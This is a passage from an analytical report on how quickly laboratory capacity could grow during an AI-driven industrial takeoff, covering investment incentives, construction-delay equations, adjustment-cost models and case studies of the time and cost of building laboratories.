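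Whether new capital would go to laboratories also depends on whether superintelligence comes before or after the industrial expansion. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view in which shortages of computing power slow AI, while construction times and regulations slow automation. AI would improve a little, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the result to improve again, in a takeoff lasting decades. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent before the industrial expansion begins. When the special economic zones open, thinking is already abundant, but the world still has roughly the same laboratories as before superintelligence.

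Governments could also choose a slower expansion. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, world leaders in this scenario cap growth at one doubling a year, and output is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. If such a cap applied to the whole economy, laboratory capacity could double more than once a year only if laboratories took a larger share of the economy's capital.

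### The case for automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett write in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research is a less valuable use of AI than many AI company leaders suggest. They agree that AI that automated all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they argue that the same AI could do most other jobs, and that companies would earn more by using it there.

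Their main evidence is that research contributed little to past growth. From 1988 to 2022, output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Private research and development accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research for roughly another 0.2, together about a fifth of the total. Additional capital per worker accounted for about half, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

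The country spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, roughly in proportion to their contributions to growth. It also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. This is a reason for investors to fund robots and factories before laboratories.

Erdil and Barnett also expect full automation of research to come late, because much of the work is practical. They list 14 tasks of medical scientists and judge that only six, including just one of the five most important, require abstract reasoning alone. By the time AI could handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and run complicated projects, it could already have replaced workers in many other jobs.

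AI has since made rapid progress on the parts of research that need no laboratory, such as programming and mathematics. This weakens the prediction that AI will automate ordinary jobs first, but it is little evidence about who will do laboratory work such as preparing tissue samples.

Past averages may also underestimate the value of future laboratories. They come from an economy in which researchers were scarce and expensive. If AI made good hypotheses abundant, an additional laboratory could be worth far more than the average laboratory was in 1990.

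Erdil and Barnett consider the related objection that the data understate the benefits of research. They respond that even if research explained all productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 10 percent more research spending would raise output by about 3 percent. That is about as much as the same percentage increase in capital would add, and half as much as the same increase in labour. But because the country spends much less on research than on capital, these figures imply that another dollar of research would eventually add roughly four times as much output as another dollar of ordinary investment. They therefore support Erdil and Barnett's view that labour matters more than research, but also suggest that society invests too little in research.

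### Why laboratories could attract money anyway

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the opposite order, with rapid research leading to rapid industrial growth. They call the first step a technology explosion, a large and sustained increase in the rate of technological progress. They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, or double roughly every year, to fit a century of progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Without physical limits, that would allow more than 300 years of progress.

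They argue that a shortage of experiments would create "very strong incentives" to pay for more. AI scientists would first direct people to run the additional experiments, and robots would take over later. Laboratories would therefore have extra staff before robots were ready, but the staff would still need instruments.

The strength of the incentive to build laboratories depends on the elasticity of substitution. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, including an elasticity of one, ten times as many laboratories would speed up progress only about 1.7-fold. If the elasticity is below one and thinking is so abundant that research has almost reached its ceiling, the same increase would speed up progress almost sixfold. Investors would therefore have the most reason to build laboratories when laboratories are the bottleneck.

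More money cannot remove every delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a model in which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. In that model, ten million times as much research effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas do not become harder to find. They acknowledge that a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clearly achievable.

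Laboratories would also have to compete for capital with very profitable alternatives. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot could pay for itself in less than six months, and expect large amounts of outside capital to go into robot production until the market is saturated. Their paper does not compare this return with the return on a new laboratory.

### Who benefits from a discovery

A company can sell everything its factory makes, but it usually keeps only part of the benefit of a discovery, because competitors copy it, patents expire and customers pay less than the product is worth to them. Erdil and Barnett write that most of what research adds to growth goes to others, which reduces the incentive to use AI for research.

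Suppose a $100 million laboratory makes discoveries worth $50 million a year to society, and its owner captures a fifth of that, or $10 million. A factory that costs the same and earns its owner $30 million a year is a better investment, even though the laboratory does more good.

Rapid growth would raise the return a laboratory must offer investors. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* puts today's real interest rate at about 5 percent and predicts that tying up capital will cost much more when the economy doubles every year. If investors could earn 70 percent a year elsewhere, the laboratory in the example would have to create $350 million of benefits a year to attract them.

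Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of delayed returns. With continuous compounding, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 78 cents today at an interest rate of 5 percent, but only 3 cents at 70 percent. Slow research could still be worth funding, because some discoveries become more valuable as the economy grows. If the economy doubled every year for five years, a process that saves energy in every factory would become about 32 times as valuable, roughly offsetting the higher interest rate. A medicine for a fixed number of patients would keep its present value only if people became willing to pay far more for it.

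Governments can fund laboratories without needing to profit from them. Public research is about a quarter of US research spending, but in the estimates that Erdil and Barnett use, it contributes about as much to productivity growth as all private research. That makes it roughly three times as effective per dollar as private research, although the two estimates come from different studies and may not be fully comparable. Laboratories could therefore grow more slowly than the rest of industry during an industrial explosion, even when more of them would benefit society, unless governments funded what private investors did not.

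## How construction delays change the growth rate

Investors who pay for a laboratory have to wait for it to be built. Most of the growth rates given so far leave out this wait, as if machines and buildings started work as soon as someone produced them. But every round of the feedback loop in *The Industrial Explosion* includes a construction project. Delays slow growth in such an economy because capital on a building site isn't yet making more capital.

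### The delay equation

Consider an economy with only one kind of capital, such as robots that build more robots. Each unit produces *a* units of new capital a year, and the economy reinvests all of it. If new capital starts work immediately, the stock grows at the rate *a*.

Now suppose that every new unit waits L years before it becomes productive. The units that start work today come from the smaller stock that existed L years ago:

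growth of the stock today = a × (stock L years ago)

If the economy grows steadily at a rate g, the stock L years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives:

g = a × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. One way to solve the equation is to put a guess into the right-hand side and use each result as the next guess. Let *a* be 0.79, Binder's rate for a fully automated economy that runs its plants round the clock, and let the wait be one year. A first guess of 0.79 gives 0.36, which then gives 0.55, and further rounds settle at 0.49.

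| Effective lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time with capital ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.09 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |

Short lags cost little. A lag of one month lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.74. With long lags, growth depends mainly on the lag itself, which is easier to see after rearranging the equation:

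g = ln(a/g) / L

Productivity now appears only inside a logarithm, so even large improvements have a modest effect. Making capital ten times as productive shortens the doubling time tenfold when there is no lag, but with a ten-year lag it only halves the doubling time, from 4.3 years to 2.2. An effective lag of more than three or four years would keep this economy below the threshold for explosive growth.

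Whether a lag counts as short depends on how fast the economy would grow without it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the lightweight solar power system, which could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Without delays, this energy requirement would limit growth to a rate of 35 a year, or one doubling a week. The materials spend an average of 2.4 days in processing, which lowers the limit to 29 a year. In an economy that would otherwise double in 0.9 years, a lag of about three and a half months would reduce the growth rate by the same proportion. Binder prefers solar to nuclear power for very rapid growth partly because large reactors take so long to build.

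### Why the effective lag is about half the construction time

In the equation, L is the effective lag, the average time a unit of capital waits before it becomes productive. It is usually shorter than the construction time because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last ones hardly wait at all. If spending is spread evenly over the build, the average wait is three months.

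This rule slightly understates the cost of long projects, because capital committed early misses more compound growth than capital committed late. For even spending over a construction time of T years, the exact growth rate is:

g = ln(1 + aT) / T

When *a* is 0.79, a four-year construction time gives a growth rate of 0.36, compared with 0.37 from the rule. A ten-year construction time gives 0.22, compared with 0.24 from the rule.

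The effective lag also depends on when the money is spent. If a laboratory's most expensive instruments arrive just before it opens, the lag is less than half the construction time. If technicians then need a year to calibrate the instruments before the laboratory can be used, that full year is added to the lag. Two years of construction with evenly spread spending, followed by a year of calibration, would therefore give an effective lag of two years.

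Design work and permits tie up little capital, so they barely increase the effective lag, but they can postpone a laboratory's opening by years. A laboratory could have a buildout time of four years and an effective lag of only one. The buildout time determines when the first new laboratory opens, while the effective lag determines how fast an economy can keep growing once its expansion is under way.

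### Delays in Binder's full model

*The AI Industrial Explosion* extends the calculation to an economy with many industries. Binder uses one effective lag for buildings and other structures and another for everything else, which is mostly equipment. He raises the capital requirement for each good to account for the growth forgone while materials are tied up during these lags. He then recalculates the economy's growth rate and repeats both steps until the rate stops changing.

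The existing data already include the ordinary cost of waiting. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year lag makes capital about 10 percent more expensive. But if the economy grew at 0.79 a year, the same wait would make capital almost five times as expensive. These are the resulting growth rates, with round-the-clock operation and the cost of robots included:

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
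|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With no equipment lag, a two-year lag for structures raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. In the one-good economy, the same lag raised it to 1.9 years. The effect is smaller here because structures make up only about half of the capital, and the other half is productive immediately.

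The published table stops at two years, but a rough extension is possible. If exactly half of the capital waits L years, the delay equation becomes:

g × (½ + ½ × e^(gL)) = a

This gives growth rates of 0.57 and 0.45 for lags of one and two years, close to Binder's 0.60 and 0.49. A five-year lag gives 0.29, a doubling time of 2.4 years, and a ten-year lag gives 0.20, a doubling time of 3.5 years. Very slow construction would therefore lengthen a one-year doubling time to several years, but not to the 23 years that today's economy takes to double.

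Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish structures in three to six months, which implies an effective lag of no more than about three months. His summary estimate more cautiously assumes lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and allows for more expensive mining and energy. In that estimate, delays lower the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59 with round-the-clock staffing, and from 1.20 to 0.95 if plants run every hour of the week. The faster economy loses a larger share of its growth, as the delay equation predicts.

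In a later calculation, Binder gives each industry its own lag, but he leaves out the order backlogs and regulatory delays that laboratories would face today. For example, he counts the three months or so it takes to make a large power transformer, but not the years buyers may wait because so many others have already ordered one. He also assumes that AI removes all regulatory and administrative time and that builders match the fastest projects completed so far. He does keep some physical minimums, such as the time concrete needs to harden.

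Leaving out backlogs makes sense for an economy that has been growing rapidly for years, because manufacturers would have expanded along with their orders, but it makes less sense when rapid growth is just beginning. If a company makes 100 electron microscopes a year and has 300 orders waiting, a new customer waits three years, however quickly the company can assemble each one. Building another factory would also take time.

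### Laboratories would run behind industry

The delay equation describes capital that reproduces itself. Laboratories don't build more laboratories, so their long-run growth won't necessarily be slower if they take longer to build than factories do.

Suppose industry doubles every year and always spends the same share of its output on laboratories, each with an effective lag of two years. The laboratories entering service today were funded two years ago, when industry was a quarter of its present size. The stock of laboratories is therefore a quarter of what it would be without the delay, and with a four-year lag it would be a sixteenth, but in both cases it still doubles every year.

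In this case, a long construction time makes laboratories scarcer relative to factories and AI systems without changing their doubling time. If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, that scarcity would hold back discovery for as long as growth continued. The delay would also slow industrial growth if that growth depended on new discoveries, since laboratories would then be part of the feedback loop.

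### Adjustment costs

Economists often model the difficulty of rapid expansion as a cost instead of a wait. An adjustment cost is the extra cost of expanding capital quickly instead of slowly, for example because builders charge more when everyone wants to build at once. Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, uses this approach. New capital works immediately in the model, but each unit becomes more expensive as the rate of expansion rises. For ordinary capital, the formula is:

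spending = I + τ × I² / (2K)

K is the existing capital stock and I is the capital added per year. The adjustment timescale τ is roughly how many years the stock needs to double without serious extra costs. If τ is two years and investors add half of the existing stock per year, each new unit costs 1.5 times the normal price.

*GATE* has a steeper formula for computing power. Valued at current chip prices, it is:

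spending = K/(χτ) × [(1 + τ × I/K)^χ − 1]

When χ (chi) is two, this formula is the same as the one for ordinary capital. The default χ is four, and users can choose values from three to five. The timescale, τ, defaults to two years and can be set from one to four. *GATE* uses it to convert construction time into a price. Epoch AI based the timescale partly on a study of 635 chip factories, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

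The table shows the average price of new capital at different speeds of expansion, as a multiple of the normal price. It leaves out wear and uses a two-year timescale in both columns, though for ordinary capital that figure is only an example.

| Doubling time of the stock | Ordinary capital | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 5.7 |
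| 3 months | 3.8 | 83 |

*GATE*'s documentation of the timescale appears to contain an error. It states that with a one-year timescale and the quadratic formula, someone who spends the value of the entire existing stock in a year loses about 70 percent of that spending to adjustment costs. Under the formula, the loss is about 27 percent, and the other 73 percent becomes new capital. At the default values for computing power, the loss is 63 percent.

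These costs are high, but a valuable enough investment can justify any of them. Suppose a disease is spreading and a government would pay up to a hundred times the normal price to double its laboratory capacity within three months. Even under the steeper formula, it could do this for 83 times the normal price. But if laboratories take a year to build, no amount of money would double capacity in three months.

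Over longer periods, a quadratic cost and a construction delay can lead to similar growth. In the one-good economy with *a* at 0.79, the quadratic cost with a two-year timescale raises the doubling time to 1.3 years, and a one-year delay raises it to 1.4 years. If capital became a hundred times as productive, the economy would double in about one month with the quadratic cost and in about two and a half months with the delay. With the steeper formula for computing power, doubling would take about four months. A severe cost penalty can therefore slow sustained growth more than a delay, but it cannot prevent a sudden expansion at the start.

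A developer can open a laboratory sooner by paying for night shifts, ordering prefabricated rooms or outbidding other customers for instruments. But past some point, more money stops helping, because concrete has to harden and technicians have to test the equipment. A realistic model of laboratory construction would need both a cost that rises with speed and a minimum delay that spending can't remove.

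Economists also disagree about how large adjustment costs should be. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions about these costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of the formula for ordinary capital. He still saw value in writing down specific formulas as "a starting point to argue about." In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. A *GATE* simulation in which capital expands within months is therefore weak evidence that builders could expand it that quickly.

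### Why delays matter most in the first years

Steady growth rates understate the effect of delays at the start of an expansion. In an economy that has grown rapidly for years, many projects are always under construction and some open every day. At the start of a takeoff, the only projects under way are those that started when growth was slow.

Suppose laboratory capacity has been growing by 3 percent a year and new laboratories take two years to build. AI then makes laboratories far more valuable, and investors order as many as industry can produce. None of these will open in the first 18 months, so capacity will grow by only about 5 percent in that time, all from earlier orders. The delay equation, with an effective lag of about one year, gives a growth rate of 0.49 per year and incorrectly predicts that capacity will double over the same period.

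In the one-good economy, this effect lasts for about one doubling. If *a* is 0.79, each new unit takes exactly one year to build, and no projects are under way at the start, the first doubling takes 2.2 years. The second takes 1.4 years, the same as in steady growth. Without the delay, each doubling would take 0.9 years.

The effect is larger in Binder's transition model of the US economy. He applies the same lag to every industry and assumes that no investment is already under way. With plants running round the clock and all output beyond today's consumption reinvested, energy output grows as follows:

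| Average lag | Time to double | Time to quadruple | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 years | 4.1 years | 6.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 7.8 years | 2.2 years |

A one-year construction lag adds 3.2 years to the first doubling but only 0.8 years to the second. The effect on the first doubling is larger because machine factories and steelworks have to expand before power stations can, and each step has its own delay.

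Saving less lengthens the transition further. If people save 30 percent of output, the first doubling takes 5.3 years with a half-year lag and 6.7 years with a one-year lag. Binder considers an average lag of about 0.3 to 0.5 years plausible for an economy with automated construction. Most companies could not achieve so short a lag today, and he acknowledges that early projects may take longer while builders learn the new methods.

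He also points out that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and heavy industry before AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition. Laboratories could get a similar head start. If governments and companies begin building them two years before AI makes experiments scarce, the first ones can open just as they are needed.

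## How long laboratories and pilot plants take to build and what they cost

Recent projects show how long construction takes, which takeoff models leave out. In 2020, a British team turned an empty building into a working virus-testing laboratory in less than three weeks, while a nuclear physics facility in Michigan took about eight years to build. Most research facilities take somewhere between these times, depending largely on whether a suitable building already exists.

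### How fast research floor space grows

The growth of US university laboratories is unusually well documented. Every two years, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys all universities and colleges that spend at least $1 million a year on research. Gibbons (2024) reports in *Science and Engineering Research Space at Academic Institutions Totaled 240 Million Square Feet* that their research space grew from 211.8 million square feet in 2013 to 240.2 million in 2023. This is about 1.3 percent a year, or a doubling time of 55 years. A longer series in NCSES's *Science and Engineering Research Facilities* (2024), which starts at 187.9 million square feet in 2007, gives a doubling time of 45 years.

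Space for laboratory sciences has recently grown even more slowly than the average. At 2013–2023 rates, space for biology and biomedicine would take about 100 years to double, compared with 30 years for engineering. But between 2007 and 2013, biological and biomedical space grew by about 4 percent a year, fast enough to double in 17 years, so the recent rate is not the fastest that builders can achieve.

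Floor space does not reflect gains from faster instruments or longer hours, and the survey leaves out companies and government laboratories.

U.S. universities started building 5.5 million square feet of research space in 2022 and 2023 for almost $7.3 billion, or about $1,300 per square foot. At that price, duplicating all of the country's academic research space would cost about $320 billion, though a full set of instruments would probably add a lot to that. The $320 billion is roughly 6 percent of the $5 trillion that the United States spends on capital each year, so the country could afford to double this space within a few years if builders and instrument makers could keep up.

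Universities' own plans are much more modest. They planned to start building 12.9 million square feet of laboratory space in 2024 and 2025. Even if they started that much every two years and never closed an old laboratory, their space would take about 37 years to double. They also often build less than they plan. They planned to start 10.6 million square feet in 2022 and 2023, almost twice what they did start.

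### Converting existing space

In an emergency, managers can convert an existing laboratory to a new use within weeks. On 9 March 2020, a scientist at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, discussed the shortage of coronavirus tests with a colleague at a nearby hospital. Harvard Gazette's *Facing a pandemic, Broad does a quick pivot* (2020) describes how the institute then converted a laboratory for clinical samples within days. WBUR's *Broad Institute Can Now Process 1,000 Coronavirus Tests A Day* (2020) reported that by 24 March the laboratory was testing patients' samples and could run more than 1,000 tests a day. The institute later raised its capacity to as many as 100,000 tests a day, according to Fox Business' *How a pioneering COVID testing lab helped keep Northeast colleges open*.

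Britain expanded its testing nationwide. The first three figures in this table come from the House of Commons Library, the British parliament's research service, and the last two from the Catapult Network, a group of British technology centres.

| Date in 2020 | UK testing capacity per day |
|---|---|
| 5 March | 2,000 |
| 4 April | 12,799 |
| 1 May | more than 100,000 |
| June | more than 120,000 |
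| September | more than 300,000 |

Capacity doubled about every ten days until May. After that, it took roughly three months to double.

Much of the early growth came from reallocating existing equipment and staff. Universities, research institutes and companies lent equipment and expertise to the new Lighthouse Laboratories, as Medicines Discovery Catapult's *The biggest diagnostic lab network in British History* (2020) describes, and volunteers from across British science helped to staff them. The laboratory that opened in an empty building in under three weeks was one of these, at Alderley Park in Cheshire, and it went on to run more than 30,000 tests a day. In a takeoff, lending would help a few urgent projects, but it could not expand every field at once, because lenders can't use the machines they have lent.

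The rush may also have reduced the quality of the work. A source told The Independent that the laboratories did not all follow the same procedures and that up to 40 percent of samples at times gave no usable result. The laboratories and the health department disputed these figures. At a 40 percent failure rate, a laboratory processing 30,000 samples a day would produce 18,000 usable results.

Testing could grow this quickly because every sample goes through the same steps. A laboratory chooses its machines, writes its procedure and designs its training once, and can then copy the production line. The samples also don't depend on each other, so many machines can process them at the same time. In more varied research, the next experiment may need a different instrument, another way of preparing the sample and a specialist to interpret the result. Scientists often can't choose the next experiment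 until they have seen the result of the previous one. Pandemic testing is therefore close to a best case for the growth of experimental capacity.

Research laboratories can also open quickly in existing rooms. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, has installed an automated system called AMP2 for studying microbes that live without oxygen. The system has 18 instruments in a room of 1,800 square feet. Ginkgo Bioworks, the supplier, announced the $4.66 million contract in July 2025 in *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025). Rickey reports in *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy* that the US energy secretary commissioned AMP2 on 4 December and that PNNL expected it to start work by January. That is about five months from announcement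 to operation, not counting the time PNNL spent choosing a supplier.

The instrument maker Danaher is also putting an automated laboratory into an existing site, the Cambridge headquarters of its subsidiary Abcam. Danaher announced the laboratory in October 2026 and expects it to start operating in early 2027 (Robinson, 2026, *Danaher to Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Research Lab*).

### New buildings and large instruments

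New laboratory buildings take years to complete. In March 2018, Congress approved $90 million for the Energy Sciences Center at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which dedicated the building three and a half years later, in October 2021 (PNNL, 2021). Construction took only about 20 months of that time. The building has 52 laboratories in 140,000 square feet, so the $90 million comes to about $640 per square foot. Washington State contributed another $8 million for scientific instruments.

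The Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine has built a smaller but more specialised laboratory, in which robots will test drugs on human tissue infected with dangerous microbes. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *LSTM opens $23m robotic AI lab for infection research* gives the cost as $23 million, and the school's own *UK's first high-security robotic AI lab opens at LSTM* (2026) gives it as £20 million. The project became public in March 2024, when the government announced a £10 million investment. Funders agreed the money in April 2025, and the laboratory officially opened in September 2026. It will not open fully until 2027, roughly three to four years after the first announcement.

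PNNL's next automated laboratory, the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC), is much larger. It will grow microbes and measure their traits with more than 100 connected instruments. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Biological and Environmental Research*, puts the total cost at $122 million. The department approved the need for the project in April 2021. PNNL broke ground on 20 October 2026 and plans to admit users in fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028, according to *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*, a page by EMSL, the part of PNNL that will run it. That is about eight years from approval to first users. The deadline for formal completion is the end of 2031.

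AMP2, a prototype for M2PC, was installed in an existing room, so comparing the two projects shows how much money and time an existing room saves. AMP2 cost about $260,000 per instrument and took at least five months. M2PC will cost up to $1.2 million per instrument and take eight years. The comparison is rough because M2PC will do a wider range of work and its budget includes a building. Even so, a government in a hurry would probably install many systems like AMP2 before building another M2PC.

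M2PC's capacity also depends on the type of experiment. The laboratory must be able to run at least 500 experiments a week that grow microbes, and its target is 2,000. For experiments that mix several species, the minimum is 100 and the target is 500. Alderley Park ran at least 100 times as many coronavirus tests a week as M2PC's highest target for experiments. A model that counted tests and experiments as equivalent would therefore treat that one testing centre as equal to at least 100 laboratories like M2PC.

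Large shared instruments can take the longest to build. Michigan State University began building the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams in 2014 or 2015 and finished it in 2022. The facility produces unstable atomic nuclei for physicists to study. Gibbons's figures imply that the federal government contributed more than $540 million. Physicists can't speed up such a project by converting an office, and they can't collect data from a half-finished accelerator.

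| Facility | Cost | Size or capacity | Start | Opening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad Institute testing laboratory (conversion) | – | 1,000 tests a day at first | March 2020 | March 2020 | WBUR |
| Alderley Park testing laboratory (conversion) | – | 30,000 tests a day | 2020 | Under three weeks later | Catapult Network |
| AMP2 (automated, existing room) | $4.66 million | 1,800 sq ft | July 2025 | January 2026 | Rickey |
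| Danaher (automated, existing site) | – | – | October 2026 | Early 2027 (planned) | Robinson |
| Energy Sciences Center (new building) | $90 million | 140,000 sq ft | March 2018 | October 2021 | PNNL |
| Liverpool (automated, high security) | £20 million | – | March 2024 | 2027 (planned) | Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine |
| M2PC (automated, new building) | $122 million | 30,800 to 34,500 sq ft | April 2021 | Fiscal year 2029 (planned) | U.S. Department of Energy |
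| Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (large instrument) | More than $540 million | – | 2014–15 | 2022 | Gibbons |

The start dates mark the first public approval, funding or announcement, except for the physics facility, where the date marks the start of construction.

Pilot plants are harder to place in this table because they range from a few tanks in a hall to a small factory. For example, OneD Battery Sciences has completed a 25,000-square-foot battery material plant in Moses Lake, Washington, which is nearly as large as M2PC, according to The Registry's *OneD Battery Sciences Announces Completion of 25,000 SQFT Manufacturing Plants*. A pilot plant needs factory-like production equipment, but engineers often have to design it for a process that nobody has run at that size. Building a pilot plant probably takes an amount of time between that of a fast factory and that of an automated laboratory.

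### Which steps AI could shorten

A laboratory project has five main steps: design, structural work, equipment delivery, installation, and commissioning, in which staff test and calibrate everything. M2PC's schedule shows how long these steps can take.

| Step | M2PC's schedule | What could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, including internal approvals | April 2021 to September 2026 | AI could draft, cost and check designs within days | Funding decisions and tests of the ground |
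| Structure | October 2026 to May 2028 | Crews could work day and night and use prefabricated rooms | Concrete has to harden |
| Equipment delivery | Up to four years from late 2025, including design and installation | AI could design custom parts and write control software | Suppliers have limited factory space and other customers |
| Installation | After May 2028 | Crews could assemble and test modules elsewhere first | Only a few people fit in a room |
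| Commissioning | Until fiscal year 2029 | Machines could run test samples all night | Cultures grow at their own speed |

The date for the structure comes from a tender notice published by ConstructConnect, in which PNNL's operator asks to occupy the building by 11 May 2028. Users would arrive 5 to 17 months later.

Design and approvals take up more than five of M2PC's eight years, so AI could shorten the project greatly without speeding up construction. But the department spreads its decisions and funding over many years, and better plans alone would not change that.

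Faster design would shorten M2PC's effective lag much less. The department lists costs of $11 million up to 2024, $19 million in each of 2025 and 2026, $35 million in 2027 and $38 million after that. If the final $38 million all falls in 2028 and users arrive in the middle of fiscal year 2029, the average wait per dollar is about 2.4 years. The true figure may be a little lower, because the 2027 money has to pay for two years of construction. If the laboratory did no useful work until its formal completion in 2031, the average wait would be about five years.

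The tender notice caps the price of the building at $30 million, about a quarter of the total budget. The contract for the automated equipment is larger, worth up to $47 million over four years, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2025).

Equipment delivery could therefore become the slowest step once AI has shortened the others. Suppose design takes three months, construction takes six, and installation and commissioning together take three. If the instruments arrive by the time the building is finished, the laboratory opens after one year. If they arrive 18 months after the design is ready, the laboratory opens after two years, and the building stands empty for a year.

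Few companies can supply such equipment. Ginkgo Bioworks won the contracts for both AMP2 and M2PC. It installed 14 robots for AMP2, and M2PC will need 97, according to SynBioBeta. If a hundred institutions ordered an M2PC in the same year, they would need 9,700 robots, as well as engineers who know how to connect them to more than 10,000 instruments. Training those engineers could take longer than building the robots.

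Ginkgo has competitors, however. PNNL awarded both contracts after a competition, and iiCON's *Key supplier appointed for one of UK's first Cat 3 robotic AI* reports that the Liverpool laboratory chose another supplier, HighRes Biosolutions. Ginkgo also builds its systems from standard carts that customers can rearrange. A company can make such carts in series and expand production much as a car maker does. This would help less with the instruments on the carts, since a shortage of one type of detector can hold up a whole laboratory.

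### The Shanghai car factory

Some of Binder's estimates assume that builders match the fastest projects completed so far. For factories, the usual example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. It went from permits to a finished plant in 168 working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) puts the cost at $2 billion and describes the end point as the final electrical work.

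The well-known figure of 168 working days for Tesla's Shanghai factory is almost eight months at five working days a week, and the factory was not yet selling cars by then. Tesla delivered the first 15 cars, all to its own employees, 357 days after construction began, according to DW's *Tesla delivers first China-made Model 3* (2019). It had received approval for the plant in July 2018, according to Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021), so the buildout time was nearly 18 months, more than twice the well-known figure. If Tesla spread its spending evenly over the 357 days, the effective lag was about half a year.

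Contractors should be able to put up laboratory buildings about as fast as Tesla put up its plant. Tesla finished a huge plant in eight months, while PNNL allows 19 months for M2PC's building of about 31,000 square feet. A small laboratory has room for fewer workers at a time, but it also needs much less steel and concrete. If PNNL's contractor also took eight months, the building would be finished 11 months sooner, but users would benefit only if the equipment were ready as well.

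The rest of the project is harder to copy. Tesla already made the same car in California, so it knew which machines it needed and how to arrange them. M2PC's designers call it the first fully connected laboratory of its kind, and its builders have to discover which arrangements work. Tesla could also decide for itself what to spend, and it expected to sell hundreds of thousands of cars a year. A public laboratory earns nothing by opening early, so its managers have less reason to pay for night shifts.

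Laboratories could come closer to Tesla's speed if institutions agreed on a few standard designs. Tesla's next plant in the same district produced its first goods nine months after construction began, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. A standard testing or cell-culture laboratory might go up as quickly. Facilities meant to do something new would be much harder to build at that speed.

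### Ranges for the effective lag

The following ranges are judgements based on these cases. The middle values describe a well-run project today and mostly assume that spending is spread evenly over construction. The low values assume an emergency, or builders and suppliers who work at about Tesla's speed. The high values describe slow projects.

| Facility | Observed buildout time | Low lag | Middle lag | High lag |
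|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of existing space | 2 weeks to 6 months | 0.03 years | 0.2 years | 1 year |
| New research building | 3.6 years | 0.4 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| New automated laboratory | 3 to 8 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Pilot plant | – | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Large shared instrument | 7 years or more | 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The middle value for conversions comes from AMP2. The middle value for new buildings comes from the Energy Sciences Center, plus a few months for installing instruments. The middle value for automated laboratories comes from Liverpool, where the lag is one to two years, depending on when in 2027 the laboratory fully opens. The high value in that row comes from M2PC and assumes that users arrive on schedule.

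The values for pilot plants are the least certain, because they combine experience from building factories and laboratories. The low value for large instruments is also speculative, because it assumes AI could halve the construction time of a machine like the one in Michigan, which no one has yet tried. Permits and validation, the formal proof that a facility's results are reliable, could add months or years to the build time in any row.

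## What robots cost and what laboratory work they can do

A finished laboratory needs technicians or robots to run it. The models in which industry doubles about once a year assume that robots can do all physical work and are cheap enough for their owners to keep buying more. Modellers include robot cost either as a payback time or as extra equipment that each industry has to buy to replace its workers.

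### How soon a robot pays for itself

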